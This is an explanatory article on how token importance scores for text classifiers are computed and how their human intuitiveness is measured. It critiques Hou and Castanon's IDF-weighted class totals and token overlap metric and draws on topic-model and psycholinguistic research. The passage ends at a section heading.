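# Measuring whether people can make sense of the words a text classifier relies on

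## Token importance scores and what it means for them to make sense

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or flag social media posts as misinformation. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's arithmetic why it put a text in a given class. Researchers therefore attach explanations to the output. A common kind scores each word by how much it contributed, and a person then judges whether the highest-scoring words make sense. That judgement is hard to measure, partly because several different properties have similar names.

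A text classifier's software first splits the text into tokens. The one-line review "This movie is not bad.", an example from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), becomes five words and a full stop. A token can also be a piece of a word. The language models BERT and RoBERTa each have a tokeniser with a limited vocabulary, and it splits words outside that vocabulary into fragments, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". A fragment such as "watch" can then get a high score on its own, from which a reader can learn very little.

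The network turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and computes an output for each class. The class with the highest output is the predicted class, whether or not it is correct. An importance score, also called an attribution or saliency score, is a number that measures a token's effect on that output (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021, *More Than Words*). Explanation tools often show the scores as colour on the text. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a scheme in which green marks words that push towards the class and red marks words that push away from it.

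### How methods produce the scores

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only "not" and "bad" affect the output for the review, and that the classifier gives these probabilities of a positive review:

| Words left in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "bad" | 0.5 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| both | 0.8 |

**Removing words.** Occlusion deletes one token at a time and records the fall. Without "not" the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.1, a score of 0.7; without "bad" it drops to 0.4, a score of 0.4. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead averages the effect of adding a token over every subset S of the other tokens, where M is the number of tokens and f the output:

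score of i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

With two tokens that matter, the average has two equal parts. Adding "not" to nothing changes the output by −0.1 and adding it to "bad" changes it by +0.7, so "not" scores 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, and it scores 0. The scores sum to 0.3, exactly the gap between 0.8 and the starting value of 0.5. So "bad" is an important word under occlusion and an irrelevant one under SHAP, for the same classifier and the same sentence. (The exact sum needs 2 to the power M subsets, which is already out of reach at around 30 tokens, so in practice SHAP works from a sample.)

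**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding shifts slightly. It can miss a token that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one input that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input made all the difference. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, an all-zero embedding) to the real input x:

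score of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy function, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. As with SHAP, the scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

**Local linear models.** *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance score, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. The linear model approximates the classifier only near that one text, so a word that matters there may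 not matter in other texts.

The **Anchors** method returns words without scoring each one. An anchor is a word, or a small set of words, that usually keeps the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. For the film review, the anchor is "not" and "bad", so the prediction should stay positive in at least 95 per cent of altered texts that keep both words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows a restaurant review with the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision, the share of altered copies containing the anchor that get the same prediction, is 0.97. Its coverage, the share of reviews in the collection that contain all four words, is 0.12.

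### What "making sense" can mean

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers who work with token scores usually measure plausibility as agreement with the words people would pick as reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the classifier is wrong.

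The LIME paper gives a clear example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from the message header. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. So the explanation looked absurd but was, as far as anyone can tell, correct. An explanation with "God" and "belief" at the top would have pleased readers more but hidden the classifier's reliance on header words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that a score should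 reflect the model's reasoning, which may not make sense at all.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so a reader's approval of the highlighted words is evidence only of plausibility. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly either. They use proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

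Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the classifier's output. An explanation can score well on this measure without helping anyone understand the classifier. For example, a method could highlight the first word of every text in the positive class and the last word of every text in the negative class. After a few examples, any reader could predict the output perfectly without knowing the reasons for it. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar hypothetical case, in which users must decide whether to rely on a system. The heat map marks random content words when the system is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with the map because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the map never reflects how the model decides.

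An explanation can also seem reasonable and still mislead. Someone who sees "not" in green on "This movie is not bad." may find that reasonable, assume "not" has the same effect in "This movie is not good." and predict the wrong class. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors with this mistake in mind. Its rule for the first sentence requires both "not" and "bad", so it plainly does not apply to the second.

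Simulatability is closely related to annotation quality, which measures whether readers find the true label. Zafar and colleagues note that the two are almost the same when the classifier is nearly always right. They differ on the texts that the classifier gets wrong, which is where explanations are most needed.

Human intuitiveness is how far a person finds that the highlighted or listed words make sense for the class. The term comes from Hou and Castanon (2023), and *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* uses it for a judgement about the actual meanings of the top-ranking tokens. A word can be plausible as a highlight in one text without being intuitive for the class. For example, highlighting "bad" in "This movie is not bad." is plausible because anyone asked to mark the reasons there would mark it, but "bad" looks like an error in a list of words typical of positive reviews.

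### The deletion test

Most of the automatic evidence for a scoring method comes from some form of deletion test. The experimenter ranks the tokens by score, removes or masks the highest-ranked ones, and measures how far the classifier's confidence or accuracy falls. A large fall is evidence for the method, because the tokens it ranked highly did affect the output.

Hou and Castanon call their test the hiding game. They mask a growing share of each text and measure the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better. They write that they mask the least important tokens first, but a lower area can be better only if the most important tokens go first. On a standard set of film-review sentences, with a RoBERTa model, the best version of their own gradient-based method scored 0.609 and a random order scored 0.77. On a set of news stories, a SHAP-type method was clearly the best,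 scoring 0.567 against 0.841 for a random order.

This procedure doesn't involve readers or the meanings of words. If the newsgroup classifier depends on "Posting", deleting that word will hurt the classifier, so an explanation with "Posting" at the top will pass the test even though a reader learns nothing about atheism from it. The same would be true of a string of random characters. Hou and Castanon concede that such experiments "don't actually provide any indication of explainability to a human", so they add a separate measure. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) reviews research in which words that people choose as reasons do not reliably do well on tests of this kind.

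Even as a check on faithfulness, the test has a known weakness. Removing words can produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that altering an image's pixels may lower the output simply because the input has become unnatural, and the same may happen with text. Removing "is" leaves "This movie not bad.", which is odd in a way that has little to do with sentiment, and "is" may get a higher importance score because of that oddness.

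### One text, or a whole class

Each score described so far belongs to a single text. To learn what the classifier treats as typical of positive reviews, a person would have to read through many highlighted reviews, which is not practical. The usual solution is to aggregate a word's scores over many texts into one score per word and class, then show the highest-scoring words as a class word list, often drawn as a word cloud. Hou and Castanon aggregate over all texts with the same predicted class, so they need no correct labels.

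A plain total favours words that are merely common. Their remedy is to weight each total by how rarely the word occurs in everyday language, for which they use a random collection of 50,000 Wikipedia articles. The number of documents that contain a word, n, is its document frequency. Inverse document frequency (IDF) turns that into a weight that grows as n shrinks. A widely used smoothed form, for a collection of N documents, is

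IDF = ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1

The 1 added to n prevents a division by zero for words that the collection lacks, and the 1 at the end keeps a word that occurs in every document from dropping to a weight of zero. For a collection of 50,000 documents the formula gives:

| Documents that contain the word | IDF |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 3.30 |
| 500 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 11.13 |
| 0 | 11.82 |

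Each tenfold drop in a word's frequency adds about 2.3 to its weight, whatever the word means, so a rare word that carries an opinion can get the same weight as a typing error.

A one-off token scores highly in a single text but is not informative about the class in general. A misspelt actor's name, for example, might occur in one review and nowhere in the reference collection. It may get a top score in that review, either because the output happened to depend on it or because deleting it left an odd sentence behind. The rarity weight then multiplies that score by nearly 12. Hou and Castanon expect that adding up scores over many texts will reduce the advantage of such tokens, but the weight increases it. The word "the" occurs in almost every review, so thousands of tiny scores add up to a large total, which a weight close to 1 does not reduce. Both the misspelt name and "the" can therefore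 reach the top of the list for positive reviews.

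## Scoring intuitiveness without people: class totals, word rarity and overlap between classes

Hou and Castanon turned the rarity-weighted class total into an automatic measure of human intuitiveness. With IDF taken from the 50,000 Wikipedia articles and the sum running over all texts x that the classifier puts in class c, the total is

weighted total of token t in class c = IDF(t) × Σ score of t in x

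They rank each class's tokens by this total and draw the top 50 as a word cloud, with larger type for larger totals. Then they count the tokens that appear in the top k for more than one class.

The paper does not state its IDF formula. With the smoothed form and some invented scores, three tokens from positive reviews might come out as follows:

| Token | Reviews containing it | Score in each | Total | IDF | Weighted total |
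|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (in 40,000 articles) | 300 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 1.22 | 3.7 |
| "touching" (in 500 articles) | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.60 | 11.2 |
| a misspelt name (in none) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 11.82 | 10.6 |

Plain totals rank "the" first and the misspelt name last. The weight ranks "touching" first, as it should, and "the" last. But it also scores the name, which appears in only one review, almost as high as a word that appears in ten.

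Hou and Castanon multiply by rarity because a token that has high scores and occurs often in a class, relative to its use in ordinary language, should represent that class. They sum over the class to limit the influence of one-off tokens, which contribute only a single text's score. They count overlap between classes because a strong sign of a positive review should not also be a strong sign of a negative one.

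These measures are sensible guesses about what readers would find intuitive, but no readers took part in the study. The paper's introduction lists token overlap under "human measures", but the only human judgement in the paper is the authors' own commentary on the word clouds and some highlighted example texts.

### The explanation method that the measure was meant to test

The measure's purpose is to compare the paper's main contribution, an explanation method called Decoded Grad-CAM, with rival methods. The paper uses RoBERTa base, a model that passes a text through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers at every token's position by mixing in numbers from all the other positions, so by layer 7 the numbers at the position of "bleak" depend on the whole sentence.

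Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition, multiplies each number at a position by the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to that number, then adds up the products. At a deep layer, the resulting score belongs to a position rather than a single token. To turn position scores into token scores, Hou and Castanon reuse the part of RoBERTa that learned to guess masked words during pretraining. For each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The method keeps the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text and multiplies each by the position's score. If a position scores 2.0 and the probabilities are 0.7 for "bleak" and 0.1 for "and", then "bleak" receives 1.4 and "and" receives 0.2. The method then adds up each token's amounts across all positions and sets negative sums to zero.

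Scoring starts at a deep layer because earlier research on BERT found mostly word order in the lower layers, syntax in the middle ones and task-specific information in the last ones. Hou and Castanon expected that starting at layer 7, and so leaving out what the first layers contribute, would remove tokens that matter for sentence structure but have little to do with the class.

### Hiding and revealing

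They tested the method on two standard datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and they used its 872 validation sentences because the test labels are not public. AG News has 7,600 test items from news stories in four classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech).

For SST-2, the rival explainers were a plain gradient, a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients, all from the AllenNLP Interpret software package. For AG News, they were seven methods from the ThermoStat package, including LIME, occlusion with a three-token window, Integrated Gradients, and a Shapley method that adds tokens in 25 random orders and averages the changes in output.

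Besides the hiding game, they ran a revealing game. It starts from a fully masked text and uncovers the most important tokens first, so a higher area under the accuracy curve is better. (The paper's appendix confirms that the hiding game masks the most important tokens first.) The main results were:

| Collection and method | Model | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
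| SST-2: Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | base | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| SST-2: Grad-CAM without decoding | base | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| SST-2: Integrated Gradients | large | 0.804 | 0.756 |
| SST-2: plain gradient | large | 0.799 | 0.756 |
| SST-2: random order | not stated | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| AG News: Shapley | base | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| AG News: Integrated Gradients | base | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| AG News: Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | base | 0.895 | 0.739 |
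| AG News: occlusion | base | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| AG News: LIME | base | 0.851 | 0.792 |
| AG News: random order | not stated | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The clear win on SST-2 is hard to interpret because the rivals explained RoBERTa large, a bigger and more accurate model. A more accurate model may stay accurate for longer as words are hidden, which would raise the hiding score of any explainer applied to it. Grad-CAM without decoding, on the small model, already beats all three rivals at hiding, which is consistent with this effect. The two Grad-CAM rows use the same model, and decoding lowers the hiding score from 0.713 to 0.609, so it seems to help on SST-2.

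On AG News, where everything ran on the base model, Decoded Grad-CAM loses its advantage. It comes third at revealing, in a near tie, and fourth at hiding, far behind Shapley. It needs much less compute than the methods ahead of it, because it takes one backward pass through the network and they take many passes. LIME may have done poorly partly because, to limit compute, its linear model was fitted to only 25 altered copies of each text.

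The choice of layer also matters. Hou and Castanon looked at all the layers and reported the best, which were layer 7 for one collection and layer 6 for the other. On AG News, layer 8 scores 0.782 at hiding, barely better than LIME. Someone with a new classifier and no labels would not know which layer to pick.

### Token overlap

Decoded Grad-CAM wins on token overlap in both collections. For C classes and lists of length k, Hou and Castanon define it as

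overlap = (shared tokens, counted for every pair of classes) / (k × C(C − 1)/2)

SST-2 has two classes and hence one pair, so with k = 50 the denominator is 50. The published lists of shared tokens give these results:

| Method (SST-2) | Tokens on both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slick, pokemon, a pair of quotation marks | 3/50 = 6% |
| Averaged gradient | pokemon, creepy, shameless, dreadful, painfully, a pair of quotation marks | 6/50 = 12% |
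| Integrated Gradients | dumb, creepy, stupid, tedious, a pair of quotation marks | 5/50 = 10% |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | none | 0/50 = 0% |

AG News has four classes, which make six pairs, so the denominator is 6 × 50 = 300. Counting the published tokens pair by pair gives:

| Pair (AG News) | Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World and Sports | 0 | 25 | 24 |
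| World and Business | 6 | 21 | 25 |
| Sports and Business | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| World and Sci/Tech | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Sports and Sci/Tech | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Business and Sci/Tech | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 89 | 120 |
| Overlap | 3.3% | 29.7% | 40.0% |

The Shapley method is missing here because of a misprint. The paper lists the same 16 shared tokens for World and Business as for World and Sci/Tech. If both lists were right, Business and Sci/Tech would also share all 16, but the tokens printed for that pair include only one of them, "Reuters".

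A token on m lists adds m(m − 1)/2 to the count, so widely shared tokens raise it disproportionately. Under occlusion, "ASHINGTON" is on all four lists and accounts for 6 of the 120. "Reuters" appears twice in some of the printed lists, probably because RoBERTa's tokeniser has separate tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one, as in "(Reuters)".

Even with those quirks, the gap between 3 per cent and 30 or 40 per cent is large. Hou and Castanon conclude that their rivals' shared tokens may be important for structure without helping to distinguish the classes. They add that removing such tokens may produce unnatural text, which may explain why the rivals do well in the hiding game. This is possible, but the published lists are weak evidence for it. Apart from some punctuation, the shared tokens are mostly words like "Tuesday", "surged", "Reuters" and "YORK", which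 have no special role in sentence structure. The rarity weight would keep structural words such as "and" off the lists in any case.

The SST-2 result may partly come from how the methods treat words that count against the predicted class. Decoded Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so if "dreadful" pulls a review towards negative but the classifier still calls the review positive, the word adds nothing to the positive list. If another method scores words only by the size of the gradient, and not its direction, the same word gets a high score and enters the positive list. The paper does not report whether the other methods tested on SST-2 kept the direction. If they didn't, some of the overlap between their class lists comes from how they handle signs, and a user could remove that overlap without changing the explanation method.

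### Why "ONDON" and "ASHINGTON" reach the lists

News agency stories open with a place in capitals, such as "AMSTERDAM (Reuters)" in one of the paper's sample texts. RoBERTa's tokeniser splits many names written in capitals because it has no single token for them, so "LONDON" becomes "L" and "ONDON", and "WASHINGTON" becomes "W" and "ASHINGTON". "ANGEL", which also appears throughout the lists, is presumably a piece of "LOS ANGELES".

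An encyclopedia often mentions London but hardly ever writes it in capitals. Suppose "London" occurs in 3,000 of the 50,000 articles and the fragment "ONDON" in none. The smoothed formula gives "London" a weight of 3.8 and "ONDON" 11.8, so the fragment can outrank "London" with less than a third of its summed score. A word in 40,000 articles, with a weight of 1.2, would need almost ten times the fragment's summed score to match it. The problem would be worse if Hou and Castanon counted whole words in Wikipedia but tokens in the news, since no fragment would ever have a match in Wikipedia.

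The fragments probably influenced the classifier, because stories with a Reuters dateline are likely to be more common in some classes than in others, and a network can learn this difference. But a person who finds "ONDON" on the list for Business learns little about business, and the fragment ranks high partly because of a mismatch between two styles of writing.

The same mismatch affects ordinary words. News stories often use "yesterday" and "Tuesday", which rarely belong in encyclopedia articles, so a Wikipedia IDF makes them look distinctive. But they are distinctive of news in general, and all four classes are news. Even Decoded Grad-CAM's short record of shared tokens shows this. Eight of its ten counts come from "ASHINGTON" (three times), "ONDON", "ANGEL", "Reuters", "yesterday" and a stray pair of backslashes. Only "Funds" and "capitalists" look related to a topic, and World and Business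 stories could reasonably share both.

The mismatch probably helps with film reviews. Wikipedia avoids opinion, so "dumb", "tedious" and "creepy" will be rarer there than in conversation, and the weight raises the words that readers expect on a list about sentiment. "Pokemon" may also benefit, since Wikipedia spells it with an accent. The choice of reference collection therefore changes a list's measured intuitiveness even when the classifier and explanation method stay the same.

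The weight also penalizes common words that carry meaning. "Not" determines the sentiment of "This movie is not bad," but it appears in a large share of all articles. If it appeared in half of them, its IDF would be 1.7, and its summed score would have to be about seven times that of an unseen token for the two to tie. Changing the reference collection doesn't fix this, because "not" is common in every kind of English.

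### Perfect scores for useless lists

Lists made only of one-off tokens would get the best possible overlap score. Suppose one list has 50 misspelt names, each from a different positive review, and the other has 50 from negative reviews. Each token occurs in one text, and each text has one predicted class, so no token can be on both lists. The overlap is 0/50, and with four classes it would be 0/300. Every token would also have the maximum IDF. The two automatic parts of the measure, the rarity weight and the overlap count, therefore both favour such lists, and only the summing over texts counts against them.

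The size of the collection then matters a lot. If the classifier splits the 872 SST-2 sentences about evenly, each class list comes from roughly 436 sentences. Many useful opinion words will occur only a few times in that many sentences, so summing can do little to separate them from words that occur once.

Random lists do almost as well on overlap as one-off tokens. Two lists of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 share on average 50 × 50 / 50,000 = 0.05 tokens, an overlap of 0.1 per cent. That is a better score than decoded Grad-CAM's 3.3 per cent on AG News, although nobody would call the random lists more intuitive.

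An explainer that gives random scores is a different case, because its scores are still added into class totals. If every token has the same average score, its total is roughly proportional to its count, and weighting by IDF gives roughly TF-IDF, a standard weight in document search. The Sports list would then probably contain "hockey" because sports stories mention hockey, and it would look quite intuitive even though the scores carried no information about the classifier. Hou and Castanon included a random baseline, averaged over 20 runs, in the hiding game but not in the overlap comparison, so readers can't tell how much of each word cloud comes from the explanation method and how much from counting words.

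The overlap count also ignores which class a token belongs to. Swapping the positive and negative lists, so that "awful" and "dull" stand for positive reviews, would leave the overlap unchanged. Hou and Castanon point out tokens with negative connotations in competing methods' word clouds for positive reviews. The plain gradient's cloud includes "menace" and "dement", and the averaged gradient's includes "terribly", "dement", "hack" and "dreadful". Of these, only "dreadful" is also among the top 50 for negative reviews, so only it raises the overlap. Hou and Castanon found the others by reading the word clouds.

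### Lessons from topic models

Researchers who study topic models have for years used a measure similar to token overlap, called topic diversity, and have written about its faults. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection into themes without labels, and each theme is shown to the user as a list of top words. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) defines topic diversity as the number of unique words across all lists divided by the total number of places on them, which is K topics times N words per topic. The study gives the range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible value is 1/K, because K identical lists still contain N unique words.

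For two classes, diversity equals 1 minus half the overlap, so the averaged gradient's 12 per cent overlap on SST-2 corresponds to a diversity of 0.94. With more classes, the two measures can rank methods differently. For example, a token on all four AG News lists takes up three places that unique words could have filled, but adds six to the overlap count.

*A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) objects to diversity measures of this type because some topics naturally share words, and describes the problem as unresolved. The objection applies to news. With occlusion, "regulators" appears on the lists for both World and Business, and "terror" on the lists for both World and Sci/Tech. A reader might well accept each word on both of its lists, but overlap counts it as just as large an error as "ONDON".

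Coherence is the extent to which the words on one list belong together. Automatic measures calculate it from how often the top words occur near each other, or in the same documents, in a reference collection. According to *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025), increasing diversity typically reduces coherence and vice versa, and a model with maximum diversity may produce topics that are harder to interpret.

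*Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* (2023) describes topic quality, a measure from Dieng and colleagues (2020) that multiplies coherence by diversity. Fifty misspelt names would have a diversity of 1, but they would hardly ever occur together in a reference collection, so their coherence and topic quality would be low. Hou and Castanon's measure has no equivalent of coherence. It would be easy to add one, since they already have the 50,000 Wikipedia articles. This would not solve every problem, because "ONDON" and "Reuters" would presumably have very high coherence in a collection of news.

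Automatic measures also exist for the highlights in a single text. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) uses two. Purity measures the proportion of stopwords (very common words such as "the") and punctuation marks among the top tokens, and a good explainer should pick few of them. Brevity groups the top tokens into clusters of synonyms using WordNet, a dictionary database, and fewer clusters are better. Purity has the same weakness as the rarity weight, because it accepts a misspelt name but penalises "not", which is on the usual stopword list of the software used. Brevity is more promising against one-off tokens. Ten unrelated names form ten clusters, whereas "funny", "amusing" and a second "funny" form one. But a review may praise the acting, the music and the plot in different words, and an explanation that picks up all of them would score worse.

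### Common words as easy words

Psychologists who study reading use word frequency in the opposite direction, treating common words as easy because readers know them. People respond faster to common words both in lexical decision tasks, where they decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters is a word, and in naming tasks, where they read a word aloud.

In *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006) tested whether a word's total occurrences or the number of documents containing it better predicts how fast people respond to it. They used three text collections and six sets of response times, the largest of which covered about 40,000 words. In all 18 combinations, people responded faster to words found in more documents, after controlling for total occurrences. In the main analyses, which controlled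 for document counts and features such as word length, total occurrences never predicted faster responses and in six combinations predicted slower ones.

The document count is the same quantity n that IDF inverts. The match is even closer than that, because Adelman and colleagues used the logarithm of the count plus one in their main analyses. The smoothed IDF formula is

IDF = [ln(N + 1) + 1] − ln(n + 1)

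The bracket is a constant, so a word's IDF is that constant minus a predictor of fast recognition. (They counted documents in general, educational and British English texts, whereas Hou and Castanon counted Wikipedia articles.) IDF weighting is meant to make a list more intuitive to people, but it therefore gives the most weight to the words that people are slowest to recognise.

This doesn't make IDF wrong, because recognising a word is different from finding that it fits a class. Everybody recognises "the", but a reader learns nothing about a film review from it. Scoring intuitiveness by familiarity would rank the three tokens from the earlier example as "the", "touching" and then the misspelt name. That correctly puts the one-off token last, but it puts an uninformative word first. Both weights are also limited because they give a word the same value whatever the class, so "touching" gets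 as much credit on the list for negative reviews as on the list for positive ones.

Familiarity scores based on how often a word occurs are only a rough proxy for whether people know it. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers report in *The word frequency effect in word processing* that frequency explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in word recognition, but only 5 to 10 per cent after allowing for related features such as word length and the age at which people learn a word. Some rare words are well known. People seldom talk about ladles and hinges but know what they are, and they can work out "unsweetened" from its parts. Three quarters of the 74,000 different words in a large collection of American film and television subtitles occur less than once per million words, yet many of them are familiar to most people. Brysbaert and colleagues therefore recommend also using word prevalence, the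 percentage of people who know a word. This would separate "ladle" from "ONDON", which a document count cannot do reliably.

Word counts predict best when they come from language that the readers have actually met, which for students means subtitles, social media and blogs more than non-fiction. *Social Media and Language Processing* (Herdağdelen and Marelli, 2017) likewise treats subtitle counts as the state of the art for predicting lexical decision times. Wikipedia is therefore a doubtful stand-in for the "everyday language" that Hou and Castanon wanted to compare with, and their IDF will overstate how unusual a word like "stupid" is to an ordinary reader.

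*Vocabulary Knowledge Predicts Lexical Processing* found a stronger frequency effect in people with poorer word knowledge, so the same list of rare words might be easy for a film critic and hard for someone still learning English. The direction of the effect also depends on the task, since rare words are harder to recall from a list but easier to tell apart from new words afterwards.

Researchers nonetheless use familiarity to measure how hard a text is. *Psycholinguistic features, design attributes, and respondent-reported cognition predict response time* used the mean subtitle frequency of the words in each of 185 health questionnaire items as one of several predictors of how long people take to answer. The reasoning was that a rare word like "platypus" takes longer to recognise than a common one like "dog". *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*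 offers AI-generated familiarity ratings as an alternative to frequency counts.

A study with readers has tested rarity against frequency in word lists, though for topic models and not for classifiers. Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, ranked the words of a topic by a mixture of two quantities. One is φ, the word's probability within the topic. The other is its lift, φ divided by the word's probability p in the whole collection, which favours words that are rare elsewhere. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

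relevance = λ log φ + (1 − λ) log(φ / p)

For a topic that drew mainly on a newsgroup about motorcycles, ranking words by probability alone (λ = 1) gave "out", "up" and some placeholders for numbers and email addresses. With λ at one third, the top words were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights".

Sievert and Shirley then showed 29 research scientists at AT&T Labs five-word lists for 50 topics, with λ chosen at random each time, and asked which of three newsgroups each list came from. On topics of medium difficulty, the estimated share of correct answers was about 53 per cent near λ = 0, where only lift counts, peaked at about 70 per cent near λ = 0.6, and fell to about 63 per cent near λ = 1, where only frequency counts. Giving rarity some weight therefore helped these readers, but using rarity alone worked less well than ignoring it. The likely cause, which Sievert and Shirley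 had noticed, is that lift can give high ranks to very rare words that occur in only one topic.

Hou and Castanon's weight favours rare words fairly gently, but their class totals lack a safeguard that φ provides. Between a word in 5 Wikipedia articles and a word in 5,000, IDF favours the rarer one by a factor of about 3. Pure lift would favour it by a factor of 1,000, and the setting that worked best for the scientists, which amounts to dividing φ by p to the power of 0.4, by a factor of about 16. But φ reflects how often a word occurs in the topic, so a word that occurs once starts with a tiny value. Such a word can still have a high class total of importance scores, because a single high score in one text can equal many small ones.

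## Combining scores over a class, and how one-off tokens reach the top

Adding up a token's scores over a class, as Hou and Castanon do, favours common words. Averaging over a word's occurrences favours rare words, because a word that occurs once keeps whatever score it got that one time. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) compares four formulas for combining scores on the output of Anchors, where the arithmetic is easy to follow because a token either is an anchor or isn't.

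In the study by Mor and colleagues, an anchor is always a single token. To test whether the prediction holds, the software keeps the token in place, masks other words, and has a small language model fill the gaps. Across all the texts that the classifier puts in a class, the researchers count how often each word occurs as an anchor (A⁺) and how often it occurs without being one (A⁻).

### Four formulas and three words

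Suppose, with invented numbers, that the texts in a positive class contain 1,000 anchors and 20,000 other tokens. "Great" occurs 100 times and is an anchor 80 times. "The" occurs 3,000 times and is an anchor 60 times, mostly by accident. "Kumar", a name, occurs once and happens to be an anchor there. Three of the formulas give these scores:

| Formula | "great" | "the" | "kumar" |
|---|---|---|---|
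| Square root: √A⁺ | 8.9 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Average: A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic score (α = 0.5, explained below) | 0.159 | −0.027 | 0.002 |

Ribeiro and colleagues used the square root in the LIME paper to choose which explanations to show a user. Taking a root never changes the order of positive numbers, so the class list is the same as one ranked by raw anchor counts. This ranking favours frequent words, so "the" comes close to "great" even though only 2 per cent of the occurrences of "the" are anchors.

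The average comes from van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, who worked with LIME scores and spelled out what each formula takes for granted. The square root assumes that a word that occurs more often has more effect on the predictions. The average assumes instead that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Both assume that scores from different texts are comparable, which is doubtful, since the size of a LIME score depends on how many words the explanation includes and how confident the classifier was. (Their formulas also use absolute values, so a word that pulls strongly against a class can climb that class's list.)

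Mor and colleagues point out that the average gives its highest possible score to a word that occurs once and is an anchor that time. In the example, one token in 21 is an anchor. If anchors fell on tokens at random at that rate, about 95 out of 2,000 words that occur once would score 1.00. These words could fill a top-50 list almost twice over without having anything to do with the class.

Van der Linden and colleagues also proposed an entropy-weighted formula, which lowers a word's score if the word matters for several classes:

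score = [1 − (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] × √A⁺

H is the entropy of the word's square-root scores across the classes. It is zero when the word scores in only one class and highest when its scores are equal in every class. Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. Suppose these are zero and the maximum possible with two classes, and that in the negative class "great" is an anchor 5 times, "the" 50 times and "kumar" never. The square roots for "great" are 8.9 in the positive class and 2.2 in the negative class, or 80 and 20 per cent of their total. Its entropy is 72 per cent of the maximum, so its score falls to 28 per cent of 8.9, or 2.5. "The" has shares of 52 and 48 per cent, so its score falls to 0.01, while the score for "kumar" stays at 1.0.

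That order is sensible, although the formula penalizes "great" heavily for 5 stray anchors out of 85. The formula lowers the score of "the" only if "the" is an anchor in both classes. Mor and colleagues found that anchors commonly appear in at most one class. If that is true of "the", its entropy is zero, its weight is 1, and its score is 7.7 again.

### Allowing for anchors that are mistakes

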